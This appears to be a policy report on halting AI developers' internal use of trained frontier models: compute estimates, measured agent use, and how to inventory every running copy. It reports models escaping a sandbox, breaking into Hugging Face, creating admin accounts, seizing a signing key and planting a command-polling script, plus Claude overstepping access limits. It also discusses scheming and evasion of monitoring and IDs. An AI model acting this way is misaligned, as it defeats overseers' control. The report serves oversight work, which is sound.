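# Stopping a developer's internal use of a frontier AI model it has already trained

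## What an internal-use halt is and how it differs from a training halt

An internal-use halt stops all or a defined part of the work that an AI developer has its own trained model do inside the company. The halt concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which only a few companies build, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Inside these companies, the models write software, run experiments, test other models and operate parts of the computing infrastructure. A training halt stops the company from making new models and further training old ones, but by itself it leaves all finished models in use.

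### From the last training step to the first day of work

A finished model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Software runs the model by combining an input, such as a question or a page of code, with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations to predict the text that should come next. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. After each batch of examples, the training software calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the result, and makes that change. After the last batch, it saves the weights. The model can then run without further changes to them, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it.

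Inference is running a trained model to produce output without changing its weights. The company uses server software called an inference engine to load a copy of the weights onto a group of chips and answer requests for output. Each running stream of work is called an instance. One loaded copy can answer many requests at once, so a company may run thousands of instances on a much smaller number of loaded copies.

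An instance becomes an agent when an ordinary program gives it tools, such as a browser or a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), and leaves it to carry out a task over many steps. The program sends the task to the engine, executes the command in the model's output, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back for the next step. This loop can run for hours. Engineers call one registered piece of such computing work a workload, whether it is an evaluation, a data-processing job or an agent session. Because the program and the model are separate, stopping one may not stop the other. Control Room, OpenAI's system for halting research jobs, cuts off the model's output, but the research program itself may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

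OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict its access. At internal deployment, employees begin using it for practical work. They can then give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document. The model's reach grows considerably after the review, even though its weights may not change.

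Internal use here means any inference that a developer runs for its own purposes rather than to serve customers. Published definitions are often narrower. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. A halt based on that definition would lapse once the first customer got access, even though the company's own agents would be running on the same weights as before. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) partly closes that gap by also counting released models that the company runs internally with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

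OpenAI's three stages leave a different gap. Testing belongs to the research stage, so an order against "internal deployment" would not cover it. OpenAI's models were being tested for hacking ability in July 2026 when they escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported that the public had access to neither version involved.

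### Four measures compared

Two other measures are easy to confuse with an internal-use halt. A developer can withhold a model from the public, or it can make the weights inaccessible by deleting or sealing them. Sealing means storing the weights encrypted or offline so that nobody can load them without the consent of an agreed key-holder.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | What ends the measure |
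|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training | Every computation that changes weights, so no new models and no improved versions of old ones | Agents inside the company, service to customers, release of finished models, preparation of the next training run | Training resumes from the last saved weights |
| Withholding public release | Outsiders' access to the new model | Training, all internal use of the new model, service to customers on older models | The company releases the model |
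| Halting internal use | The developer's own inference on the model: agents, coding assistants, grading, data generation, evaluations | Service to customers (unless the order covers that too), work by staff, use of other models, training that needs no output from the halted model | The inference engines accept the company's requests again |
| Deleting or sealing the weights | All inference on the model, for customers too, and all further training of it | Other models, any copy that the deletion missed, the data and code for training a similar model | The key-holder unseals the weights; after deletion, only a new training run |

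Withholding release is the weakest of the four at limiting work inside the company, since it only cuts off outsiders. OpenAI has publicly held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell from that decision alone whether staff or agents still work with it. A halt to internal use leaves the weights and chips in place, so it is easy to reverse but also easy to break. Deletion is hard to reverse, but it requires finding every copy, and the people who trained the model can train another.

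An internal-use halt can also cover only some uses of the model. Stix and colleagues distinguish between light professional help, work support (where staff hand over part of a project), and use as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on whole projects. A halt could end only the virtual-worker use and let engineers keep their chat assistant. It could instead depend on which tools the model can use. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI paused frontier inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

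### Where training and use overlap

Training and internal use, which the table treats as separate, overlap in practice, mainly because of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the model's weights based on how well it did.

Consider one round of RL on a programming problem. The software sends the problem to an inference engine, say, sixteen times, and the model produces sixteen different attempts, each of which may involve many rounds of writing code, running it and reading the errors. A grader gives each attempt a score. Only then do the weights change, in the simplest version of the method by this rule:

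new weights = old weights + η × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(yᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score of the sixteen attempts, and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to attempt yᵢ. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move each weight to make that attempt more probable, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The update makes attempts that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. It is the only part of the round that changes the weights. Everything before it is inference, and the computation on the chips looks much like that of an agent solving the same problem for an engineer.

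OpenAI's Control Room registers what the company calls research inference. This includes sampling agents' attempts for training and for evaluation, as well as data processing (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). One switch can therefore stop both an RL experiment and an evaluation.

Already trained models also do much of the work around training. Delaney and colleagues mention models that help produce artificial training text, RL tasks, evaluations and the data meant to shape a successor's behaviour, and models that act as evaluators during training. Other models monitor training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes reviewer models that examine a model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that read the full record and decide whether a person should step in. These systems cover all of OpenAI's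 frontier RL runs and evaluations, as well as staff use of Codex, its coding agent.

The effect of a halt therefore depends heavily on its wording. If an order forbids only changes to weights, the developer may still run the sampling half of RL, store millions of graded attempts and apply the updates when the order ends. It may also improve its agents through better tools and instructions. If the order instead forbids all inference for the company's own purposes, RL stops too, because it cannot proceed without attempts. Training on text that people wrote could continue, but without the models that filter the data, test the result or watch for misbehaviour, which would undercut the order's safety purpose. An order could exempt monitoring, but then some trained models would keep running and someone would have to check that they only monitor. A workable order probably has to list kinds of workload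 and state whether each may continue. Unless such a list narrows it, an internal-use halt includes the attempts made in RL.

### Why the newest model works inside its developer first

Some gap between internal use and release is unavoidable. After training a model, a developer needs time for testing, safety work and product engineering, and some of that work involves using the model. The clearest recent example of this gap is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that an early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

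OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think that the gap has since shortened, and cite three weeks of outside safety testing for GPT-5. As they concede in a footnote, this is weak evidence, because three weeks is how long METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access before the launch, and OpenAI may have been using the model internally for longer. Developers seldom publish when internal use began. Whatever the usual gap, a rule that takes effect only at release allows weeks or months of internal use first, and it never applies to a model that isn't released to the public.

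Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, expected commercial motives to widen the gap. In an April 2025 primer, they argued that researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do research may earn the company more through internal use than through sales. Keeping the model internal also denies it to competitors. The public record so far supports this only in part. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but both cited safety and security. Neither cited research advantage, though a company with that motive would have little reason to announce it.

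### The risks, and which halt reaches them

The primer focuses on two dangers. The first is loss of control when a company hands AI research over to a model that is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could do good work for months, earn more computing power and wider permissions, and use them to weaken the monitoring or tamper with its successor. The second is that a small group with sole access to a rapidly improving model could gather economic and political power, in the extreme case enough for a coup. If the improvement came from better software alone, there would be no new data centres to alert outsiders.

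Both dangers grow with a feedback loop, in which a model speeds up research, the research yields a better model, and the better model takes over the research. In an example, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms improve enough each year to reach the same performance with a third of the computing power, a threefold gain. If AI help raises the yearly gain to ninefold, a threefold gain takes six months, since solving 9ᵗ = 3 gives t = ½. They call this tripling the rate of progress, which is a slip or at least a loose use of the word. These gains compound, so a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, and research goes twice as fast. Tripling the rate would give a yearly gain of 3³ = 27, and a threefold gain would take four months. The usual measure here is the research speed multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers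 alone. In this example it is 2.

A training halt and an internal-use halt interrupt this loop at different points. Under a training halt, the company trains no successor, but the existing model can keep finding better algorithms, which the company applies once training resumes. Under an internal-use halt, people continue their research at something closer to the pace they would manage without the model, and they may still train a successor by methods that don't need the halted model's output.

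Other harms from internal use do not depend on training a successor model, so a training halt does not address them. Delaney and colleagues list sabotage of safety research, misuse by employees and theft of the weights, including by the model itself. They note that staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

The primer acknowledged that no public evidence then showed what access internal models had, and much of its argument was conjecture. More is known now. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that often kept looking for ways around the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models had stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on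 data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. These cases show that models in testing and internal use overstep limits and that the effects can reach outsiders, but whether the models scheme remains an open question. In November 2026 Apollo Research began a four-month assessment inside OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the claims it will examine is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

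Whether an internal-use halt is worth ordering depends on whether it can be enforced and verified, and on how much it would slow research. The developer has to find every running copy, including those inside training jobs and automated tools, and shut them off without relying on the AI agents to cooperate. Outsiders need a way to check that the copies are off and stay off. The benefit depends on how much the halted model was speeding up research, and on how well staff can manage with older models or a competitor's. If the drawbacks of a full stop are too great, a milder option is an inference cap, which limits the computing power a developer may use for internal use of its models.

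## How much work a trained model does inside its developer

When a developer halts training, it can use the freed chips to run the finished model. Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of how many instances those chips could run.

### From training chips to running instances

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of one. To process one token, the chips multiply each weight by a number from earlier in the calculation and add the result to a running total. Inference therefore takes about 2 operations per weight per token. Engineers usually call weights parameters when counting them.

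Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. The chips first run the model on the token, at the usual 2 operations per parameter, and compare its prediction with the real text. Then they work backwards through the model's layers. At each layer they calculate how a change to each parameter would affect the error, and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the first run, so together they add 4 operations per parameter and bring the total to 6.

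Suppose a model has N parameters and its developer trained it on D tokens. The same number of operations would be enough to process T tokens in use:

2 × N × T = 6 × N × D, so T = 3D

N cancels out, so the result holds for a model of any size.

A hypothetical cluster that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days could generate up to 90 trillion tokens in the next 90 days. That is up to 11.6 million tokens a second, enough to run about 230,000 instances at once if each writes 50 tokens a second.

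This number is too high, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Training text exists in full from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes, each new token depends on the one before, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again at every step. The inference engine advances many instances together so that they share each fetch. But each instance also has its own stored record of the text so far, which the chips must fetch separately, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. If generation ran at a fifth of the efficiency of training, which is only an assumption, the cluster could support about 46,000 instances. At half the efficiency it could support about 115,000, and at a twentieth about 12,000.

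Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. This applies to both training and inference, so the threefold ratio stays the same. The distinction matters more when estimating token output from the speed of the chips. If the hypothetical model had 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, the cluster would have performed about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second during training. Dividing that by 2 × 100 billion gives the earlier figure of 11.6 million tokens a second. Using the full 2 trillion instead would give a twentieth of that figure and badly underestimate how many instances the cluster can run. The total still determines how many chips each loaded copy needs, because all 2 trillion parameters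 have to sit in memory.

Agents also complicate the count. They read a lot of code and command output, and reading also takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, which leaves less compute for writing. But an agent often waits for a test or an experiment to finish, and the engine can serve other agents in the meantime. The estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, but it comes to at least tens of thousands of instances, on top of any that the developer was already running on other chips.

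### Where the instances work

Coding is the best-documented use. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct Claude and review the code it writes. Claude also reviews code. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes an automated reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

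Agents also run experiments. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

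In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for roughly $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A strict training halt would limit such work, because many AI experiments involve training a small model. Agents could still prepare these experiments, and could run them if the order exempted small training runs.

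Grading and data production are less visible because they often run as automated steps in a larger process. Monitoring often runs the same way. At Anthropic, an online monitor checks every action by the agents on the company's main internal platform before it takes effect, and a separate system examines the records afterwards.

Agents find and repair infrastructure faults. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change in everyday support. Several teams held office hours for researchers with technical problems, but attendance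 fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

The remaining uses are closer to ordinary office work, such as status reports, summaries of results and feedback on drafts. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All six grew between January and August 2026. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and supervising experiments have grown notably since then. High-level planning is still a very small share of what the agents write.

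### What the developers have measured

Both companies published figures on the scale of this work in September 2026. Anthropic published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported them in detail. The table also includes Anthropic's earlier figure on code.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
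|---|---|---|
| Agents at Anthropic, August 2026 | About 30,000 at any one time | Agents doing research and engineering on the most-used internal platform only |
| Work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | AI research and development in which Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
| Code by Claude at Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Lines merged into the production codebase that the company's records attribute to Claude |
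| Agent labour at OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time of all agents in the research organisation, in eight-hour days, compared with the staff's labour |
| Agent spending at OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Over $600 a day for the median researcher | Inference, valued at the prices customers pay |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the main platform alone ran between five and six agents per employee. OpenAI's ratio is about 25 hours of agent running time per researcher per working day, or roughly one agent per researcher working around the clock. Use varies widely between people. The 90th-percentile user at OpenAI consumes over $7,000 of inference a day, more than ten times the median.

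Many of the 30,000 agents are also short sessions rather than long-running jobs. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the rate as one to two per thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If all of them came from the main platform, the average session would last only three to six minutes. The average would be longer if some came from other platforms, as they may, but a list of the agents running at a given moment would still go out of date quickly.

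The 26% figure is based on a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI does the work with no person involved. "Leads" is AL4. At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal records, and placed more than 90% of it at AL3 or above and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work carries a risk.

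Its figure for code is more reliable because it comes from counting lines. The company's leaders have publicly claimed 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. Neither percentage measures how much work Claude saves. Engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Outsiders have been more doubtful, including Redwood Research in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

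OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also the company's own assessment. All the figures here are self-reported, and both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they were measuring. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

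### How often people have to step in

OpenAI's data are the clearest evidence that these agents do not work alone. The company used an AI classifier to sort researchers' tasks by how long a person would need for them and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

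Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Its standard is stricter than OpenAI's, because it counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without corrections, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks in which a person had to correct the agent. However, another Claude model judged whether Anthropic's sessions succeeded.

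People also remain better at choosing what to do next, at least when they are on the right track. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

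Anthropic's monitoring figures don't measure how often an engineer had to explain a task again or throw away a result. They cover suspected dangerous behaviour. The online monitor blocked only about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August, and the later review sends about 50 cases a week to people. Supervising the agents' ordinary work also takes staff time, and Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. A developer with enough chips for 46,000 more instances may not have enough people to direct them and check their work.

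### How much computing power goes to internal use

The best recent evidence on how a developer divides its computing power comes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took up to $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use together. These uses together took at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025.

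The filing does not show how much of the $5.93 billion was spent on internal inference. Anthropic's September measurement of computing power gives the share used for safety, which was about 6% of the total for AI research and development in a sample week in July. OpenAI's report covers agent use and some training workloads but does not include a company-wide split. None of these documents gives a current breakdown into training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers.

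Even a complete breakdown would depend on how reinforcement learning (RL) is classified. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard set of categories that counts the attempts a model makes during RL as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. This choice can move a large share of the total. Under the assumptions of the hypothetical cluster, generating a token takes 2 operations at a fifth of the usual efficiency, and so uses as much chip time as 10 operations of training. Learning from that token requires 6 operations. Inference would then take up 10/16 of the chip time in such an RL run, or about 63%, although most people would call the whole run training.

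The contracts behind these costs require Anthropic to make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. If it had to stop training, it would still be paying for much of the capacity and would have good reason to run finished models on it. Much of that capacity might go to customers, whose demand exceeds the available computing power according to the filing, and the company's own agents could use the rest.

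## Finding every running copy of the model

By 23 July 2026, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work by the family of internal research models behind the Hugging Face break-in. Six days later they found another member of the family still in use. It was a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and it was getting little traffic, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Only a small number of staff had ever used the main model involved, so halting a company's main coding model would need a much larger search.

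### What an inventory has to list

A search for running copies has to cover the stored weights, the engines, the endpoints (the network addresses where engines receive requests), the jobs and agents that send those requests, and the credentials they use, such as passwords and digital keys. No single list covers all of these. Each has its own records, and each set of records loses entries in a different way.

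| Layer | Record that normally exists | How an entry goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | File listings of the storage system | Someone copies the files to a backup, another region or a local disk |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The training run's log of what it saved and where | The run ends, its owner changes teams and the files stay |
| Descendants (models made from the original) | An entry in a model registry, ideally with the parent's name | A researcher makes one as a quick experiment and never registers it |
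| Inference engines | The cluster scheduler's list of which job holds which chips | An engine runs inside a job listed as something else |
| Endpoints | The settings of the gateway that routes requests | A program contacts the engine directly |
| Workloads | A job register | Old code starts work without registering |
| Agent sessions and sub-agents | Transcripts and tool logs | A session ends within minutes, or a sub-agent looks like an ordinary program |
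| Scheduled jobs | Timetables on servers and in code repositories | The job is not running when someone looks |
| Credentials | The identity system's list of accounts and keys | Agents share a key, copy it to a file or create a new account |

Stored weights are easier to find because they take up so much space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes. Engineers can also find exact copies by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But they often compress weights to one byte or less so that the model needs fewer chips. A compressed copy has a different size and checksum but can do nearly everything the original can. Checkpoints, the copies saved during training, add to the number of files to find. A 90-day run that saved one every hour would produce 2,160 of them, and the last few would be almost as capable as the finished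 model. After its July search, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

An engine is harder to overlook than a file because it occupies working chips. The developer may also have a record of the engine software. An OpenAI job advertisement, for example, describes checks on each version of the engine before it goes to production or research. Such a record would show which versions exist, but not where each one is running. A list of jobs can't replace a list of engines, because one job can use several engines and one engine can serve several jobs, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains. An engine can therefore stay loaded after a job ends.

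If customers keep their access during the halt, staff could still reach the model's endpoints through an ordinary customer account. The records therefore have to show who is making each request as well as which model answers it.

Scheduled jobs are easy to miss in a snapshot of what is running. An evaluation that runs for half an hour every night is active for 1/48 of the day. Ten checks at random times would miss it with probability (47/48)¹⁰, or about 81%. To find these jobs, someone has to read the job schedules, including those that individual teams keep in their own code.

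Credentials matter because agents can create new ones. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, along with six pods (groups of running programs that a cluster manages as a unit). Agents had also obtained a signing key that let them produce new administrator credentials. Deleting the accounts does not prevent this, so the company also has to replace the key. Many research workloads had shared one credential by design, which makes it harder to tell from access records which agent did what.

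### Keeping track of agents and sub-agents

Agent sessions are too short and numerous to list by hand. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's outputs and requests, monitoring its activity in real time, and logging its inputs and outputs. The proposal explicitly included agents that only their developer uses. An identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and whether a person or another agent started it.

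Logs are also needed because work can continue under a new identifier. If someone stops an agent and starts another with the same instructions and stored memory, the new agent may continue the first one's work. An investigator would have to combine the two agents' logs to see this. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity in detail, but adds that traditional monitoring still can't keep up with their speed and scale.

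Sub-agents are the weak point. An agent can call a copy of itself through an ordinary programming interface, or train or program a different agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* warned in 2024 that there was no method for determining when this had happened. Later that year, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, described how identifiers could at least preserve the connection where the company running the model can see it. Each identifier has two parts:

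system identifier : instance identifier

All instances of the same system share the part of the ID before the colon, and the part after the colon is unique to each instance. If an agent starts 40 others, each new agent's ID links back to the original agent's, so responders can follow the links and stop all 41. A session that someone saves and reloads keeps its ID. If a session splits into two branches, each branch gets a new ID that links to the original session. A system built from several instances also gets its own ID, linked to its parts.

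The links are easy to break. A user can paste the text of an old session into a new one, or combine the output of two instances in a private program that the operator never sees. Finding such connections would require comparing inputs across sessions, which the paper calls invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. An attacker might also alter an ID in transit, forge one or attach a real one to the wrong instance. Digital signatures make forgery harder, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that IDs can be stolen too. It compares them to the process IDs that an operating system uses to monitor and restrict programs, and doubts that an agent ID system could extend to all software. This limit matters here because agents write and start a lot of ordinary software.

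Privacy is a major objection to detailed agent records in public use, but a weaker one inside a company that already logs its employees' work. The company controls the engines and can refuse any request that lacks an ID. OpenAI does this in its research clusters with Control Room, which gives each job an ID that the engine checks. Raj reports that every job involving agents must also link to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe. However, each ID covers a whole job, whereas Chan and colleagues wanted one for every instance. If a job runs a thousand agents under one ID, the company can stop them all together, but it can't tell from the ID alone which agent started which.

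### When a descendant counts as the same model

An inventory also needs a rule for which models to include. Researchers fine-tune a model by training it further, usually on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. They distil it by training another model, often a smaller one, to imitate its outputs. The rule can identify models by name, by lineage (what they were made from) or by capability (what they can do), and the choice determines which fine-tuned and distilled models the halt covers.

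| Candidate | By name | By lineage | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Usually covered | Covered | Covered |
| Late training checkpoint | Often missed | Covered | Probably covered |
| Version fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests | Often missed | Covered | Covered |
| Small model distilled from its outputs | Missed | Covered only if training data counts | Depends on test results |
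| Successor trained on tasks that the model graded | Missed | Covered only if grading counts | Probably covered |
| Unrelated model of equal ability | Missed | Missed | Covered |

Names are easy to check but unreliable. *IDs for AI Systems* observed in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model. In July 2026, a second internal model obtained administrator access to OpenAI's package server. OpenAI said this model belonged to the same family as its next model, Astra, but was distinct because it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. An order to stop "Astra" would not clearly cover that model.

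Tracing lineage works well for finding fine-tuned models. OpenAI used this approach on 25 July, when it stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends giving a fine-tuned system a new identifier that links to the original, which would make such an order easier to carry out. Even without records, engineers can compare the models' weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting values have weights that do not line up.

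A model distilled from another has its own weights and may have a different design, so only records of its training data show the connection. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI's incident report says that the company will extend its alignment evaluations to internal models that serve as "teachers for distillation". But if a successor counted as a descendant whenever the original model wrote some of its training text, graded its attempts or filtered its data, nearly every later model would count too. An order could set a minimum, such as a certain share of training data produced by the original model, though any figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

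A rule that covers models by capability avoids the need to trace their ancestry. OpenAI already uses such a rule to decide what to monitor. Its expanded monitoring covers training and evaluations with tools for models at "GPT-5.6 Sol level or above", plus all inference with Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In a halt, however, measuring a model's capability would require running it, which the order forbids. Results also depend on the tools and computation that testers allow, so a developer could keep a descendant below the threshold by limiting either one. And a threshold low enough to catch good distilled models may also stop the older models that staff would fall back on.

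The most workable rule is probably to stop everything that shares the model's weights, whatever its name, and to use capability tests to decide whether to stop distilled models and successors, which would stay off until someone had tested them under an exemption. The rule would still miss an unrelated model of equal ability. That makes sense if the concern is a fault in one particular model, but it defeats the purpose if the concern is fast AI research in general.

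### Copies held by third parties

Much of the search takes place on other companies' property. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Program Manager, Compute Infrastructure* describes a fleet of chips that supports customer products and training. The fleet is spread across cloud providers, bare-metal servers (whole machines without a shared cloud layer) and data centres. Another OpenAI advertisement mentions third-party operators and colocation providers, which rent out space and power for other companies' machines.

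The developer normally controls the software on rented chips, so it can search them much as it searches its own chips. It may know less about the provider's backups and disk snapshots. The provider's records can also help, since the provider bills for chips whether or not the developer has registered the engines on them. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that compute providers could help oversee large deployments because these use noticeable amounts of resources. A few stray engines among thousands of legitimate ones would be much harder to spot.

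Hardware partners may also hold copies. According to a third advertisement, OpenAI builds "secure partner-side execution environments" to help infrastructure companies and chip makers prepare new hardware for its models. Testing a frontier model in one of these would put a copy of its weights, perhaps encrypted, on a machine that the developer doesn't operate. A contract can require the partner to delete the weights and confirm that it has done so, but the partner may miss copies that its own inventory doesn't list.

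Outside evaluators can often work through an account and an endpoint, without the weights. The inventory should list those accounts, and the order should state whether tests that an evaluator runs at the developer's request count as internal use. A business customer may also modify a model that it accesses through the developer and offer the result to others. The developer then sees requests from that customer but not from the people using its service, who could include the developer's own staff.

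Agents can also leave software running on outside machines. During the July break-in, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers, and the script fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. It contained no model, and nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the agents copied their own weights. But a script like this can keep running after every engine has stopped, and anyone who can edit the dataset can give it commands. A complete search therefore has to include the programs that agents have installed.

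### Estimating what the register misses

A company can check its register by searching for engines that are not on it. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that OpenAI continuously uses agents and scripts to search for engines started without Control Room, and that no independent body has published a check of the system. A sweep that finds nothing new is encouraging, but a company needs to compare two sweeps to estimate how many engines were missed.

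Suppose team A finds 400 engines, team B finds 380, and 360 appear on both lists. Together they have seen 400 + 380 − 360 = 420 engines. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, a method known as capture-recapture. Team A found 360 of the 380 engines on team B's list, or 94.7%. If it found the same share of all engines, then:

total ≈ 400 ÷ (360/380) = 400 × 380 / 360 ≈ 422

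Both teams have therefore missed about two engines. The standard error is about 1.6, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 420 to 425. The overlap between the lists matters more than their length. If only 200 engines appeared on both lists, the same formula would give a total of 760, of which the teams would have seen 580.

The calculation assumes that the sweeps are independent, meaning that team A is no more likely to miss an engine if team B also missed it. Suppose another 30 engines run on a partner's hardware that neither team can reach. The lists and the estimate of 422 would stay the same, but the true total would be 452, and nobody could detect the shortfall from the two lists alone.

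The estimate is also too low when both teams tend to miss the same engines. Suppose there are 400 ordinary engines and 50 well-hidden ones, and each team has a 95% chance of finding any given ordinary engine but only a 10% chance of finding any given hidden one. On average, each team finds 380 ordinary engines and 5 hidden ones. About 361.5 engines appear on both lists, nearly all of them ordinary, so the formula gives 385² / 361.5 ≈ 410, when the true number is 450. The overlap is large mostly because both teams are good at finding the ordinary engines, so it can make the search look more thorough than it was.

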